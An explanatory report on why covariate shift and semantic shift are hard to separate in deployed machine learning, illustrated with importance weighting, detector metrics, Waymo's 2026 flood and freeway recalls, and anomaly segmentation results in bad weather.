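# Why covariate shift and semantic shift are hard to separate in deployed machine learning systems

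## The two kinds of shift and the argument that the split is too clean

A machine learning classifier learns from labelled examples and then assigns labels to unlabelled inputs. Its test accuracy is a guide to its accuracy in use only while the test inputs and the inputs in use come from the same probability distribution. When the distributions differ, the difference is called distribution shift. This is common, for example when roads look different in winter, hospitals replace their scanners, or road authorities put up signs that did not exist when engineers collected the training images.

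Let X be an input, such as a photograph, and Y its correct label. Training examples come from a joint distribution P_train(X, Y), and examples seen in deployment come from P_test(X, Y). Each distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is for a given input.

Researchers mostly sort shifts into two kinds. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Familiar things look different, but the correct label for any given input does not change. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace this definition to Shimodaira (2000). Under semantic shift, the model receives inputs whose correct label is missing from the label set, the fixed list of classes it chooses from. For example, a classifier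 for dogs and cats cannot correctly label a photograph of a fox.

Engineers want a model to keep working under covariate shift and to stop under semantic shift, so their response depends on which one has occurred. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) object in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that the two often occur together in real deployments. This is called joint shift, whether both shifts occur in the same deployment or in the same input. How much joint shift undermines the distinction depends partly on what "semantic shift" means, and researchers define it differently.

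### Rival definitions of semantic shift

Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, write it as a change in P(Y), the overall label frequencies, although they have unseen classes in mind. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, use sets instead of probabilities, so an input has shifted semantically if its label is outside the training label set. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat semantic shift as a category that includes label shift, in which P(Y) changes but the inputs for each label look the same, and concept shift, in which P(X) stays the same but the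 labelling changes.

The definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of predicting a diagnosis from symptoms while the prevalence of diseases changes. In an epidemic of a disease already in the label set, P(Y) changes, so the formula of Gabetni and colleagues applies. No new label has appeared, so there is no semantic shift by Zhang and colleagues' definition. P(Y|X) usually changes as well, by Bayes' rule. For example, a cough is more likely to mean influenza when influenza is widespread. The chapter's example of concept shift is the name for soft drinks, which varies across the United States. The correct label for the same can then depends on the region, even if no class is new.

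| Definition of semantic shift | New class appears | Known class becomes more common | Known label changes meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamang and colleagues: label probabilities for a given input change | Yes | Yes, where classes overlap | Yes |
| Gabetni and colleagues: overall label frequencies change | Yes | Yes, read literally | Only if the frequencies change |
| Zhang and colleagues: label lies outside the training set | Yes | No | No |
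| Hodge and colleagues: label shift or concept shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of three-dimensional sensing, defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y) that often introduces new categories or alters existing ones. This partly overlaps with the label-set definition, which is the narrowest of the definitions and the easiest to check once the correct label is known. The rest of this report uses "semantic shift" in the label-set sense, except when discussing an author's own definition.

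In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) describe another problem with defining the shift through P(Y|X). Training data determine P(Y|X) only on the support of the training distribution, the region where training inputs occur. Outside the support, the training-time P(Y|X) can take any value without contradicting the training distribution. Inputs from new classes often fall there, so whether P(Y|X) has changed for them has no definite answer. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measures of such a change, which average the difference in labelling over the inputs, then become arbitrary. They propose a measure that matches test inputs with nearby training inputs and compares the labels in each pair. The matching uses optimal transport, which finds the plan that moves the probability mass of one distribution onto another over the least total distance, with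 an added entropy term that makes the plan unique. Because the measure needs labels from both training and test data, it is better suited to analysing a shift afterwards than to detecting one as it happens.

Covariate shift has the same problem. If a training set contains no foggy images, no statistic computed from it can establish that P(Y|X) is the same in fog. People make that judgement because they know that a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) even defines covariate shift so that test inputs reach regions disjoint from the training inputs, which makes cases like the foggy images the standard ones.

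*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines both shifts by image frequencies instead of labels. Semantic shift occurs when the coarse, low-frequency content changes but the fine detail that goes with it does not, and covariate shift occurs when the reverse holds. A program can compute this from images alone, but the results can differ from those of a label-based definition. Thick fog, for example, lightens whole regions of an image. This changes the coarse content, so fog would not count as covariate shift even though every label stays the same.

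In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in passing that a shift in P(Y) naturally triggers a shift in P(X), because new classes bring new images. A change in P(X) can therefore come from either kind of shift. Telling them apart requires the labels, which a deployed system does not have and provably cannot always infer from the inputs.

### Opposite responses

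Gabetni and colleagues summarize the standard advice as "models should be invariant to covariate shift but sensitive to semantic shift". Each goal has its own methods.

For covariate shift the classic remedy is importance weighting. An engineer wants a model h with a low expected error on test inputs but has labels only for training inputs. The remedy is to count each training example in proportion to how much more common its input is in use:

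w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

R_test(h) = E_train[ w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) ]

Here R_test(h) is the expected error in use, ℓ is the loss (a number for how wrong the prediction h(x) is when the correct label is y), and E_train is an average over the training distribution. Kimura and Hino give the full derivation. The training average is an integral over p_train(x) · p_train(y|x), and the denominator of the weight cancels p_train(x), leaving p_test(x). Under covariate shift, p_train(y|x) equals p_test(y|x), so the integral becomes the expected error on the test distribution. For example, if fog appears in 10% of training images and 40% of test images and nothing else differs, each foggy training image gets a weight of 4 and each clear one a weight of two thirds.

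The replacement step is invalid once P(Y|X) changes. The cancellation is invalid for any input with p_train(x) = 0, where, as *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out, the weight would have to be infinite. Even when both steps are valid, the method is numerically unstable on small samples, as Kimura and Hino note. The usual fixes are to raise the weight to a power between 0 and 1 or to mix some of the test density into the denominator. Both improve stability but introduce bias. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) addresses the harder case where the test data extend beyond the training support.

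The textbook chapter recommends estimating the weights by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from unlabelled test inputs, then converting its output into the ratio. If the unlabelled pool contains new signs, they also affect the estimate, and known signs that resemble them are wrongly given more weight.

Domain adaptation has the same goal. Engineers train a model on labelled data from a source setting and use a sample from the target setting, often unlabelled, to narrow the gap between the two. In domain generalisation, engineers have no target sample, so they train on one or more sources and look for features that will carry over to a new setting. Both methods assume that the classes stay the same.

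The advice for semantic shift is to withhold the prediction. Researchers call data from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and other data out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for how unusual an input looks and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score uses the classifier's highest class probability, on the assumption that low confidence suggests a novel input. A flagged input can go to a human or trigger a fallback. In open-set recognition, a classifier must label the known classes accurately and reject the unknown ones. Yang and colleagues regard this as the same problem as OOD detection, but benchmarked differently. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD detection researchers take the unknown inputs from other datasets.

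The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is itself confusing. Tamang et al. and Jaziri et al. apply it to both kinds of shift. Zhang et al. consider a blurred image of a dog in-distribution because its label is still "dog", and a good detector has to accept it in what they call full-spectrum detection. Yet keeping predictions correct on such images is called OOD generalisation.

Most evaluations of detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, so a perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. Many also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. By convention, ID inputs are the positives, so FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.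 Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it generally changes FPR@95. Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are. That is convenient in a laboratory, but it means operators can't learn from either metric what share of their alarms deserve attention.

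The rule that a model should adapt to covariate shift and refuse inputs with semantic shift has exceptions. Yang and colleagues accept that in a high-risk task such as medical imaging, it may be better for a model to refuse any input that deviates from its training data, whatever the label. Gabetni and colleagues argue for detecting covariate shift in its own right, as a warning that predictions may be becoming unreliable in finance, healthcare or sensor systems. Both positions make it more useful to know which shift has occurred, but ordinary detectors are poor at telling the two apart. Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors on models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using altered images of the known classes and images from other datasets. The detectors separated each kind of OOD input from ordinary inputs well, but the scores for the different kinds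 overlapped heavily, and accuracy dropped markedly when the researchers used the scores to identify which kind an input was.

### The case against the split

Tamang and colleagues review methods for both shifts and conclude that the distinction, though useful in theory, "may be overly simplistic" for practical problems, because the shifts often occur together and intertwine. Their example is an autonomous car that faces changing weather (covariate shift) and new or altered road signs (semantic shift) at the same time. They argue that researchers have divided their work along the same split. Transfer learning, domain adaptation and domain generalisation address covariate shift, while open-set recognition, OOD detection, anomaly detection and continual learning, which updates a model as new data and classes arrive, address semantic shift. They want a single framework that adapts and detects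 without sacrificing either, and they call for definitions, metrics and datasets that cover combined shifts.

They admit that their own taxonomy does not separate the two shifts cleanly. They file open-set domain adaptation under covariate shift, although it allows the target data to contain classes that the source lacks. The safety literature has similar overlaps. Hodge and colleagues list importing a car designed for US roads to the UK as a cause of covariate shift, because vehicles, weather and road layout differ there. But British roads also have signs that American training data lack, so the move brings both shifts. The same review does list some changes that can cause either shift or both, such as a car taking a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route is closed.

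*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls joint shifts "more common than not in healthcare", but it uses the term for simultaneous changes in several components of P(X, Y), such as P(X) and P(Y|X), which need not involve a new class. The statistical theory of combined shifts leaves out new classes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts in which the ratio of test density to training density is a function of X times a function of Y, and shows that any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. In this model, the test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution, so a class with zero probability in training, such as a new road sign, also has zero probability in use.

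*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two orthogonal axes, which offers a reasonable reply to Tamang and colleagues. On this view, a new sign in fog has a coordinate on each axis. The two shifts can occur together and still be distinct, just as height and weight can be measured separately even though some people are both tall and heavy. Interaction between the shifts would count against the split, for example if fog changed how well a detector picks out new signs, or if new signs spoiled a model's adaptation to fog. The road-sign example makes it plausible that the shifts occur together, but it includes no measurement of interaction.

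### The missing term in the risk formula

The formal part of the survey by Tamang and colleagues sits badly with its argument. They introduce covariate and semantic shift as "two independent distribution shifts" and state the goal of learning as

argmin R_OOD(f) = argmin R_cov(f) + argmin R_sem(f)

where R_cov and R_sem are the risks, or expected losses, of a model f under each shift, and argmin picks out the model with the lowest risk. As printed, the right-hand side adds two models together, which is presumably a slip. The sensible reading is that the total risk is R_cov + R_sem and that one model should minimise the sum. In the accompanying text a test input undergoes no shift, or a shift in covariates, or a shift in semantics. An input that has undergone both gets no term.

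"Independent" is an odd word for these shifts in any case. By the survey's definitions, covariate shift requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed and semantic shift requires it to change, so no single test distribution can satisfy both. A defender could reply that new signs in fog therefore belong under R_sem, since the survey allows P(X) to change in semantic shift. This rescues the sum, but R_sem then depends on the weather, and nobody can measure it with clear pictures of new classes. It is better to keep four groups apart and weight the risk in each by its share π of the inputs:

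R = π_0 · R_0 + π_c · R_c + π_s · R_s + π_cs · R_cs

The subscripts 0, c, s and cs stand for no shift, covariate shift only, semantic shift only, and both. Experiments on each shift alone can estimate R_0, R_c and R_s, but R_cs can still take any value.

The table uses made-up figures to illustrate why this matters. Suppose a sign classifier with an OOD detector processes 1,000 images, some taken in fog and some showing signs outside its label set.

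| Images | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signs, clear weather | 700 | 5% | 35 |
| Known signs, fog | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| New signs, clear weather | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| New signs, fog | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | | 203 |

Of the 203 alarms, 68 (33%) concern new signs. If the detector handled 900 known and 100 new signs in clear weather, it would raise 105 alarms, 45 for known signs and 60 for new ones, so 57% would concern new signs. Fog nearly doubles the number of alarms. The detector catches slightly more of the new signs in fog, 68 instead of 60, but most of its alarms are false.

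A benchmark in clear weather would not have predicted this. On that benchmark, the detector accepts 95% of known signs and wrongly accepts 40% of new ones, so its FPR@95 is 40%, counting in-distribution inputs as positives. In the mixed stream, the same threshold accepts only 765 of the 900 known signs, or 85%, so the benchmark figure no longer describes the detector's performance.

A separate benchmark for fog would fill in the table's second row, known signs in fog, but not its fourth, new signs in fog. The fourth rate can't be found by adding the two effects, because fog raises the flagging rate by 45 points and novelty raises it by 55, which on top of the original 5% makes 105%. If fog hid every other cue, the detector would flag new signs in fog at the same 50% rate as known ones and miss 20 of the 40. At the invented rate of 80%, it misses 8. An alarm is also stronger evidence of a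 new sign in clear weather, where the detector is twelve times as likely to flag a new sign as a known one, than in fog, where it is only 1.6 times as likely.

The operator of this system sees 203 alarms and no labels. If she attributes the surge to fog and adapts the classifier to the flagged images, she trains it on 68 images of new signs, which it can only label wrongly. If she attributes the surge to new signs and rejects every flagged image, she discards 135 images of signs the classifier was built to read.

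## Robotaxis on flooded roads and closed ramps in 2026

Four of the recalls that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued in 2026 concern places where normal driving had become wrong: flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it carried out these recalls by changing the software or restricting where and when the cars drive, without returning any car to a workshop.

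Waymo files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, for each recall. In the flood and construction reports, Waymo gives dates, counts and a description of the defect, but does not disclose how the driving software works internally and left the field for the cause blank. Waymo does not mention covariate or semantic shift in either report, so sorting the incidents by kind of shift is an interpretation that neither Waymo nor NHTSA has endorsed.

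### Deep water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo says the defect is that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane they may be unable to cross, and that a car that enters such water can lose control.

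That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems in vehicles that can drive without a human driver.

The filing does not name the city, but the details match an incident in San Antonio, where storms in April swept away an empty Waymo car (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026). Waymo had opened the service there to passengers in late February and had added the airport only days before the flood. It suspended service in San Antonio, and in May a downpour stranded another of its cars in Atlanta. CultureMap San Antonio also reports that Waymo pulled 3,791 vehicles nationwide after the Atlanta incident, but according to the filing, that figure relates to the April flood, and all 3,791 systems received the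 new restrictions on 20 April.

Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September, after a few weeks of driving there without customers. By then it had made its weather alerts react faster to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's navigation.

Flooding disrupted Waymo's robotaxis again in San Francisco on 18 November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports, Waymo tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car blocked traffic at the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

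### Closed ramps and cones on the freeway

The incidents behind the construction-zone recall began in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of those cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble started where "the lanes were kind of all merging".

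Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covers 3,871 systems, all fifth-generation, because only that generation could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The software remedy addressed both possibilities. According to the version of the filing that Waymo sent to NHTSA on 2 July, the update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and let remote staff help a car that enters one. It resumed freeway driving starting 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could drive without a human driver had the new software.

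Cars kept entering closed lanes. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

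The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrective actions and restrictions already in place (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. It had previously allowed freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

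Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy. The other follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November.

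The counts are easy to mix up, because the flood and construction figures differ by only 80.

| Recall | Generations covered | Systems or vehicles | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (26E026) | Fifth and sixth | 3,791 | Weather limits and map changes |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | Fifth | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | Fifth and sixth | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
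| Police directing traffic | Fifth and sixth | 4,488 | New software |

The November figure comes from Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gives 3,871, a number probably copied from the June filing. The larger November count also makes it hard to judge the June software. Eleven incidents in six weeks show that the update did not solve the problem, but without the number of freeway miles, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the update made them less frequent.

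A failed fix also doesn't prove that there was distribution shift. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, in most cases after a software update meant to prevent it. School buses with flashing red lights are common on American roads, and software can handle them badly without any shift.

### One storm, two shifts

A storm darkens the scene and leaves reflections on the asphalt and water drops on the sensors. Hodge and colleagues list rain or fog heavier than the maximum designers anticipated as a cause of covariate shift. The same storm can also cover a lane with water so deep that the car should stop, rather than just drive carefully as it would on a wet road. If the software has no class for deep water on the road, the storm has caused semantic shift as well.

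A common cause makes the two changes coincide far more often than they would by chance. In a made-up example, cars drive a million stretches of road, 20,000 of them in storms. Floods cover 200 of the stormy stretches and 10 of the others, where the cause might be something like a burst water main. If storms and floods were unrelated, only 2% of the 210 flooded stretches, or about 4, would be driven in storms. In this example 200 are, nearly fifty times as many. Testing a flood detector only in clear weather would therefore cover the conditions of only about 5% of the floods.

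The label-set definition of semantic shift fits the San Antonio case badly, though. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross, so the software could already represent the hazard in some form. The car also slowed down, so it had not misread a familiar thing, for example by taking the flood for wet asphalt. The failure came between the detection and the choice to drive on. Hodge and colleagues divide the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Waymo's account of the flood points to an error in deciding, whereas the two kinds of shift, as researchers define them for classifiers, explain errors in understanding.

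The word "potentially" in the filing allows another reading, in which the software gave only a modest probability that the water was too deep. Slowing down may then have been a reasonable response to a poor estimate, and the fault would lie in perception. The defect is limited to higher-speed roads, which suggests that road speed affected the response, perhaps because stopping in fast traffic is dangerous. Waymo does not confirm this. Its later changes fit both readings, since it worked on detecting floodwater and on navigating around it. A recall filing cannot isolate the effect of weather on detection the way experiments with images of fog, snow and darkness can.

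Shallow and deep water can look the same from above. Suppose that 2% of the lanes with a certain appearance are too deep to cross after ordinary rain, but 40% are in a flash flood. For an identical image, the probability that the correct label is "impassable" has then risen from 2% to 40%. P(Y|X) has changed, so this is not pure covariate shift, yet no class is new. A rule of slowing down and driving on would be wrong 2% of the time after ordinary rain and 40% of the time in the flood.

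Hodge and colleagues also describe a distinction from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A sensory shift changes what the system observes, while a semantic shift changes how the environment responds to its actions, as when the tyres have less grip. Floodwater causes both shifts. This distinction describes the San Antonio case better than the label-set definition does, but "semantic" here means something other than a missing class.

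The freeway cases are ambiguous for a different reason. A closure sign that the software fails to recognise may be a type it never learned, or a known type in an unfamiliar position. Waymo's description of the Phoenix events is compatible with both. Cones are familiar objects, but their arrangement is what closes a lane, so the kind of shift depends on how engineers wrote the labels, which Waymo has not published. If the labels are objects, an unusual row of cones across a lane is covariate shift, because every object in it is already labelled. If the labels are lane states and "closed" is not among them, the same row is semantic shift.

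The patrol cars on Highway 280 raise the same question. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break an officer turns on the patrol car's lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes to keep traffic behind from passing. Police cars are familiar, but one driven this way imposes a temporary speed limit that isn't posted on any sign. The difficulty at the intersection was different because the officer's instruction still applied after the officer disappeared from view, so the car needed a memory of the scene more than a better classifier.

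Waymo has the sensor recordings from all seven Bay Area cars, but it still used "and/or" when it described the defect. This wording does not show that Waymo was unable to tell a failure of recognition from a failure of priorities, because different cars may have failed in different ways and companies have legal reasons to describe defects broadly.

A new city can change the weather, the road layout and the signs all at once, as a move from US to British roads does. Hodge and colleagues identify a double shift in a hospital robot that moves from working with staff to working with patients. The San Antonio flood came within two months of the launch there, so it may be a similar case, but one flood is little evidence that the newness of the city mattered. Waymo's cars also entered closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area, where they had been driving on freeways since the previous year.

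### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo introduced an interim remedy for flooding without needing to settle these questions. It narrowed the operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which an automated vehicle is approved to drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads.

The filing gives no formula, but the logic is to estimate flood risk from the weather, location and road type, all of which are known before a camera captures any water, and to keep the car away when the risk is too high. Waymo could act within a day because this works whether the software would misread the flood, miss it, or detect it and drive on. The permanent fix took much longer, and NHTSA still described it as under development on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded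 Roadway* (2026).

Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show why this works. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe, so the car's safety case does not cover it. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it. The danger comes from situations that the approval covers but the model has not learned. Developers can reduce these by training the model on more data, but Waymo's interim remedy reduced them by withdrawing the approval. The flooded road was inside the domain on the morning of 20 April, and roads with a similar risk were outside it by the end of the day, with no reported change to the perception software.

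This method reduces service, even on roads that stay dry, and it depends on an accurate forecast. The Atlanta and San Francisco cars got stuck after the April restrictions had taken effect. That does not prove that the restrictions failed, because they were meant for higher-speed roads and the San Francisco cars were at city intersections. But Waymo had anticipated the San Francisco storm and had already taken some cars off the road, and two of the remaining cars still got stuck in the water.

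Lane closures are harder to exclude in this way. Road authorities schedule most construction, so Waymo can add planned closures to its maps, but no forecast covers a traffic break or cones that a crew has just moved. The only domain limit that reliably avoids these is staying off freeways altogether, and both California and Waymo chose it in November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit.

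Waymo needs to diagnose the failure before it can widen the domain again. California will lift its ban once the company demonstrates effective corrective action, and the right correction depends on what went wrong. More training images of closure signs and cones would help if the software fails to recognise a closed lane, but would do little if it recognises the closure and swerves into the lane to avoid something else.

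## Unknown objects in fog, snow and darkness

Waymo's recall filings don't show whether bad weather makes a system worse at detecting objects that belong to none of its classes. Researchers can test this on street images in which every pixel is labeled.

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel of an image a label, such as road, car or person. Most of the segmentation models discussed here were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street images with 19 labelled classes. Anomaly segmentation is OOD detection that gives each pixel a novelty score. A single image can contain both covariate and semantic shift. On a snowy street, the road is still a known class but looks different, which is covariate shift. A dog crossing that road combines both shifts, because Cityscapes has no class for dogs.

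Researchers measure how well a model labels known classes by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two cover, then average over the classes. They measure the novelty score by average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, averaged over the possible thresholds. A random score achieves an AP equal to the share of unknown pixels in the data. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier benchmarks in which that share ranges from 0.12% to 13.83%, so AP figures from different datasets are not comparable. In this field, FPR@95 is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.

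### Why fog raises the novelty score

The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest class probability. A model computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a patch of road gets raw scores of 6 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for wall. The probability of road is then 98% and the novelty score is 2%. Fog washes out the edges and textures the model responds to. If this halves all three raw scores, the probability of road drops to 82% and the novelty score rises to 18%, although the patch is still road.

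A cardboard box on the same road in clear weather might get raw scores of 2, 1.2 and 1, which gives a novelty score of 45%. A threshold of 10% flags the box, but it also flags the whole road in fog. Raising the threshold to 20% stops the foggy road from being flagged, but any object that scores between 10% and 20% is then missed.

Other scores have the same weakness. Many detectors use an energy score, which depends on the overall strength of the network's raw outputs, because unknown objects tend to activate the network weakly. Xia and colleagues point out that unfamiliar or difficult examples of known classes can also activate it weakly.

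In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) added artificial smog to a street image and found that PEBAL, then one of the best detectors, gave ordinary pixels higher novelty scores. Real scenes can also mislead detectors. The benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) includes roads whose wet or gravel surface a detector may mistake for an anomaly. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), detectors trained on German streets produced many false alarms on Indian roads, and still more at night, though this comparison rests on example images.

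Training the model on altered images with the usual labels can teach it that foggy road is road. However, every strange-looking pixel in those images belongs to one of the 19 known classes, so the training doesn't penalise the model for being equally confident about an unknown object, such as a box, in fog.

Test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself on unlabelled inputs during use, can have the same side effect. A common method minimises entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. This makes the model more confident about foggy road, as intended, but also about objects it has never seen. Gao, Yan and He found that minimising entropy indiscriminately lowered the novelty scores of new classes and led to poor detection.

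### Generating fog and unknown objects together

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) supply the missing counterexamples in *Generalize or Detect?* by generating training images that contain both shifts. They paste the outline of an object from ADE20K, another labelled image collection, into the label map of a Cityscapes image, using only object types that Cityscapes lacks. ControlNet, an image generator based on Stable Diffusion, then draws a new street scene from the edited map. A text prompt mentions the object on the road and specifies one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, and day or night.

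The generator redraws the whole scene, so it changes the appearance of cars and pedestrians along with the weather. Ordinary robustness training mostly alters an image as a whole, for example by blurring it or changing its colours. Gao and colleagues found that detectors combined with such training still tended to flag known objects as unknown when they looked new, such as cars in unusual colours.

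The generator sometimes omits the object or draws a familiar one instead. The researchers therefore use a general segmentation tool to outline whatever appears in the intended place, and regenerate the image if that outline overlaps too little with the intended one. They also reject objects to which a pretrained segmentation model gives a very low novelty score, since these are probably cars or other known things. This second filter may also remove unknown objects that the model confidently mistakes for known ones, which are the cases where a detector most needs training.

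Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers freeze the segmentation network and train only the function that computes the novelty score. Let u_new be the score of a pixel from an unknown object, u_old the score of a known-class pixel in an original image, and u_alt the score of a known-class pixel in a generated image. The loss adds up, over many such pixels,

max(0, λ₁ − (u_new − u_old)) + max(0, λ₂ − (u_new − u_alt)) + max(0, λ₃ + (u_alt − u_old))

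The first two terms penalise unknown objects whose scores are not clearly above those of known classes, whether in original or generated images. The third penalises known classes for scoring higher in a generated image than in its original. In one of the paper's settings, λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 5 and λ₃ = 5. With these values, if an obstacle scores 6, ordinary road 0 and foggy road 4, the loss is 4 + 3 + 9 = 16. Raising the obstacle's score to 10 and lowering the foggy road's to 1 reduces the loss to 6.

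In the second stage, the researchers also train the network's features and add the usual loss for labelling known classes. In the generated images, they compute this loss only on the 80% of pixels where it is lowest, because a very high loss often means the generator drew something other than what the map specified. Training everything in one stage gave worse results, which they attribute to a poorly calibrated novelty score disrupting the features.

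### Results on known classes and unknown objects

Two of the test sets have labels for both known classes and unknown objects. ACDC-POC has 200 real images of fog, rain, snow and night with generated objects painted in, and MUAD has 240 computer-generated scenes. The table gives results in per cent for models built on the DeepLabv3+ segmentation network. Higher is better for AP and mIoU, and lower is better for FPR@95.

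| Method | Shift it targets | ACDC-POC: AP | FPR@95 | mIoU | MUAD: AP | FPR@95 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Neither | 3.92 | 55.50 | 46.89 | 1.34 | 72.78 | 29.47 |
| Image alterations | Covariate | 2.09 | 72.79 | 48.60 | 0.99 | 81.08 | 29.42 |
| RobustNet | Covariate | 4.39 | 62.65 | 47.41 | 2.27 | 58.64 | 32.18 |
| PEBAL | Semantic | 20.67 | 14.35 | 45.59 | 7.81 | 47.56 | 29.08 |
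| RPL | Mainly semantic | 77.84 | 1.20 | 46.35 | 27.70 | 24.45 | 29.86 |
| Detection training plus image alterations | Both | 80.65 | 1.30 | 46.76 | 20.97 | 20.37 | 27.83 |
| Gao and colleagues | Both | 82.41 | 1.01 | 54.12 | 36.08 | 18.74 | 31.33 |

Training with image alterations alone worsened the detection of unknown objects, as predicted. On ACDC-POC it improved the labelling of known classes by 1.7 points, but the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as unknown rose from 55.5% to 72.8%. Models with standard training barely detect unknown objects, however, so detection had little room to get worse. Making a model robust to weather doesn't always worsen detection. RobustNet, which makes features less sensitive to changes of style, improved all three measures on MUAD.

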